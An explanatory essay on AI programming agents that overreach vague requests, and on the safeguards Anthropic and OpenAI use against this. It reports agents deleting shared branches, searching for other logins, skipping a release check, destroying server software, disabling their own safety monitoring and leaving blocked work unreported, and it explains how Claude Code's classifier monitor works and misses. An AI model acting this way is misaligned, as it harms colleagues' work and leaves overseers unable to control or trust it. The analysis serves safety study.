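A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers usually have local branches on their own computers and remote ones on a server the whole team uses. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the local ones, where a mistake affects nobody else.

This and three more cases come from examples that Anthropic adapted from its log:

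| What the agent had to go on | The gap | The apparent assumption | The act | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Local or remote, and how old is "old" | Remote branches count, and their names show which are old | Listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern and issued a delete command | Loss of branches that colleagues may need |
| "Cancel my job" | Which job on the cluster | The job with the most similar name is the user's | Tried to delete that job | Could have stopped someone else's work |
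| A task that hit a login error | Whether the agent may use other logins | Any login that works will do | Searched settings and configuration files for access tokens | Could have used a login meant for another task |
| A script that needed debugging | Who may see it | Nothing in it is confidential | Prepared a command to post it on an outside website | Could have exposed private material |

"Cancel my job" resembles the request to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, since in both cases the person asking assumes that exactly one record fits. The agent looked before acting, but it treated a similar name as proof of ownership.

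*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint posted on the software site GitHub by a user called lasertiger, describes a session with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running the model GPT-6 Sol. By this account, the agent was supposed only to restart a server, but it wrecked containers (isolated packages of running software) and systemd, the software that starts and manages a Linux machine's services. The user puts the loss at more than $10,000. "Reboot the server" names both the action and the object, so it lacks the usual gaps. It does leave open how far an agent may go if an ordinary restart fails, but one angry customer's report can't establish that a failed restart led to the damage.

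### Guesses, slips and broken bans

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, understanding the goal but going beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

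The first two can produce the same command. An agent might delete a colleague's branch because it thinks the branch belongs to the user, an honest mistake that checking the owner would have prevented. Or it might know who owns the branch and expect the user to be pleased anyway, in which case checking wouldn't have helped. A reader can't tell these cases apart from a log of commands, and the agent's own explanation may not be accurate.

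Some losses don't involve misreading the instructions. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the deletion followed a "variable collision". That usually means two parts of a program used the same name for different things, so a command meant for one folder could reach another. A clearer instruction would probably not have prevented this.

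Asking a question helps when an agent lacks information, but not when it disregards an explicit ban. If the user had said "leave the remote branches alone" and the agent had deleted them, it would have had all the information it needed. Such an agent needs a barrier it can't cross, such as an account without permission to delete remote branches.

One case in Anthropic's log falls between the two. A command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. The user may not have forbidden this, but somebody had installed the check for a reason, and its failure was much stronger evidence of a limit than silence would have been. In October 2026, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety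 monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

### Asking a second model for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people who see so many eventually stop reading them closely. Claude Code's auto mode has a second model, the classifier, decide instead. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without this check. Most other actions go through a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags.

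The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether the action would serve the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't permit a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order.

Anthropic tested the system on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

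| Measure | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts unnecessary blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but lets more overeager actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier versions. Both the agent and the classifier read too much into the request.

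The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of the agent's lookups, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back in, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. A version given only the commands missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

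Under the look-or-ask standard, an agent may cancel "my job" if a complete search shows that the user has only one. Because the lookups are hidden from the classifier, it can't distinguish a job number the agent found from one the agent made up.

Delegation creates a similar problem. When one agent gives part of a task to another, the second receives the order as if it came from a user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the order at handoff, while the user's original words are still available for comparison.

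When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and calls in the user. An unnecessary block usually leads to one extra attempt, so a strict reading of permission is more tolerable than it would be if every block ended the session.

### Incidents without a denominator

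The 52 overeager actions are too few to estimate the classifier's miss rate precisely. If it missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample is also selective, because it includes only actions that somebody refused at the time or flagged later. An overeager action that a tired user approved, and that did no visible damage, would probably never have entered the collection.

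The published cases also don't show how often agents overreach. They are equally consistent with 1 in 1,000 actions being overeager and with 1 in 100. If the error rates in the table hold, then at the lower rate the classifier would stop about eight overeager actions in 10,000 and miss two, while blocking 40 harmless ones. At the higher rate, it would stop 83 overeager actions and miss 17.

The people who publish these cases also have interests that may bias their reports. Anthropic uses its examples to introduce a product designed to block such failures, a customer who has lost money has an interest in blaming the agent, and newspapers favor dramatic failures, such as the loss of a home directory. The reports still show that such failures happen outside tests and which kinds of permission developers need to check.

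Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on letting an agent run unchecked, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the system caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's testing. Both assessments can be true if few people review carefully. An October update announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several paid plans.

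### Doing less and not saying so

An agent can also fail by stopping early or narrowing the job without telling anyone. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two other tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

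These are test results rather than incidents, but the same behavior could mislead users in deployment. An agent asked to clean up ten branches might be unable to open three, clean up the other seven and report that it has finished. It may have understood the request perfectly, but the user has no reason to look for the remaining three. Horvitz's advice to do less but do it correctly works only if the user learns what the system left undone.

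### What OpenAI asks of its models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the first of the five values is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people want instead of following their words literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

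A model's freedom to infer what users want has a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user may regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. A new rule also forbids getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden part.

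The model should use context to interpret a request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other evidence of people's preferences. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from this history or let it override the details of a request. For example, a user who once deleted every old branch may not be asking for that today.

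An earlier version (OpenAI, October 2025) covered scope in detail. Before a long task, the user and the model were to agree on which smaller goals the model could pursue, what it could spend or change, and when it had to pause. In one example, the user asked the model to book everything for a business trip to London, and a good reply listed the model's guesses for approval, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget. Once they had agreed on the scope, the model had to stay within it, even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warned that too many trivial confirmations would teach people to approve everything, as Anthropic saw with its 93% approval rate.

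For irreversible actions, the October 2025 version recommended backups, trial runs and alternatives that are easy to undo. The 2026 revision expands the guidance on side effects but moves it from "root" level, which users can't change, to "user" level, which they can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. A vague request would not count as an explicit override, so the default caution should still apply.

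OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which is evidence of what the company wants. The incidents show how far behaviour can depart from the Spec.

### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it mostly prefers explaining its reasons to giving Claude fixed rules, because rules can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. It accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some absolute rules for especially high-stakes behaviour. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character.

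An agent using judgment still has to interpret silence. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, considers a company that uses Claude for customer service on one software product. If a customer asks for general coding help, the commentator thinks Claude should mostly give it, since the company could have ruled this out and chose not to. As with a missing danger ping, this inference fails if the sender was in a hurry or never thought of the possibility. The commentator recommends that companies state their limits and the reasons for them.

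Auto mode treats silence the opposite way, as a lack of permission. The stakes can justify the difference. An agent that gives a few minutes of unwanted coding help wastes a little money, but one that deletes a branch may erase weeks of someone's work.

### One vague request under both sets of rules

The instruction "Clean up the old branches" doesn't specify which branches count as old, whether to include remote ones, or whether to delete them. Suppose that deleting the remote branches without asking would save the user two minutes if the user wants them gone, but waste two hours of a colleague's time if not. Horvitz's threshold is then 120 / (2 + 120), so the agent should be more than 98% sure that the user wants them deleted before it goes ahead. The instruction can hardly provide that much certainty without context.

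In a closely parallel example from OpenAI's October 2025 version, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The request names the action and the period, but the approved response still shows a list first and suggests archiving instead of deleting. By the same reasoning, an agent with the vaguer request about branches should list them and ask before deleting any. The 2026 revision supports the same approach, unless the user has explicitly waived the caution or the context makes the answer clear.

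Anthropic's constitution leaves more to Claude's judgment, and a sensible assistant might well remove a few local branches whose changes are already in the main code. Auto mode is stricter and, in Anthropic's example, would block a mass deletion, so Claude would have to find another way, such as presenting a list. If the user did want everything deleted, this is under-interpretation and wastes a little of their time.

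The two companies therefore end up with much the same behaviour for remote branches. They may differ over local ones, where a mistake does less damage and the request is closer to sufficient permission.

The agent's question also has to be specific. If the agent asks "Shall I delete the old branches?" and the user says "yes", the agent still doesn't know whether to delete the remote ones. A list that marks each branch as local or remote, with its owner and the date of its last change, shows the user what a "yes" would delete.
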